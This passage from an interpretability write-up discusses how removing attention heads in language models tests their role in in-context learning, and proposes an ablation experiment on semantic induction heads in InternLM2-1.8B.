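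Even that wouldn't show which function of a shared head matters. If one head both copies labels and signals the task, sparing it preserves both functions, and its effect counts toward the function vector group.

The method of removal could also contribute. Crosbie and Shutova replaced a head's output with its average over ordinary sentences, while Yin and Steinhardt used its average over few-shot prompts. The second average keeps anything the head always outputs on a list of examples, so using it should do less damage. The method probably isn't the main cause, because Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they replaced the output with zeros or with the outputs of other heads. Studies also choose heads differently, so two that both remove "induction heads" may remove quite different sets. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, ranks heads by copying score and takes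 the top 2% in each layer.

### The missing test of semantic induction heads

No published experiment seems to have removed the heads with the highest relation indexes and measured few-shot learning. Ren and colleagues removed no heads, and they argue for a "crucial role" based on when the heads appear in training. Crosbie and Shutova cite Ren and colleagues' paper and use a larger model from the same family, but they choose heads by prefix matching.

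The experiment would be cheap on a model as small as InternLM2-1.8B. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Compute the relation index from the source token's vector on half of the texts, and subtract the score for a matched but unrelated word.
2. Score all the heads for prefix matching, concept copying and function vectors as well.
3. Remove the 12 heads with the highest relation scores, about 3% of the total, using their average output over few-shot prompts. Then repeat this with a set that excludes the top 2% on each of the other three scores.
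4. For comparison, remove 12 random heads from the same layers, with many different draws, and the top 12 of each other kind.
5. Test each altered model with zero, five, ten and 20 examples.

Ren and colleagues' true-or-false tasks suit the purpose best because they use the kinds of relation that the heads are supposed to encode. But the "false" examples always contain a month, so a model could identify them without checking the relation. A better version would contrast "solve, problem: true" with "solve, carpet: false", where the model has to check whether the noun is a plausible object of the verb. The tests should also include exact copying of random tokens and a task unrelated to grammar. With 1,000 prompts and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a drop of five points would be easy to distinguish from sampling noise.

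If Ren and colleagues are right, removing the relation heads should reduce the benefit from examples by more than removing any random set of heads does, and the effect should remain when the removed set excludes the other kinds of head. If accuracy falls just as much with no examples in the prompt, the heads carry knowledge of grammar that the model needs anyway and don't specifically help it learn from context. If the effect disappears once the set excludes function vector heads, the relation index has mostly identified those heads. A lack of any effect would be harder to interpret, because other heads might compensate.

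A blocking experiment could then check the mechanism by preventing the heads from attending to the source token while leaving the rest of their attention alone. If the heads work as Ren and colleagues describe, this should reduce in-context learning about as much as removing them does. If the reduction is much smaller, the heads help in some other way.

Ren and colleagues also make a claim about development during training, which can't be tested on a finished model. They could test it by repeating the removal of these heads on their 20-layer model at each saved checkpoint from step 1,000 to step 3,000, the period in which it began to give correct answers. If removing semantic induction heads made no difference until much later, they could hardly be responsible for the first correct answers.
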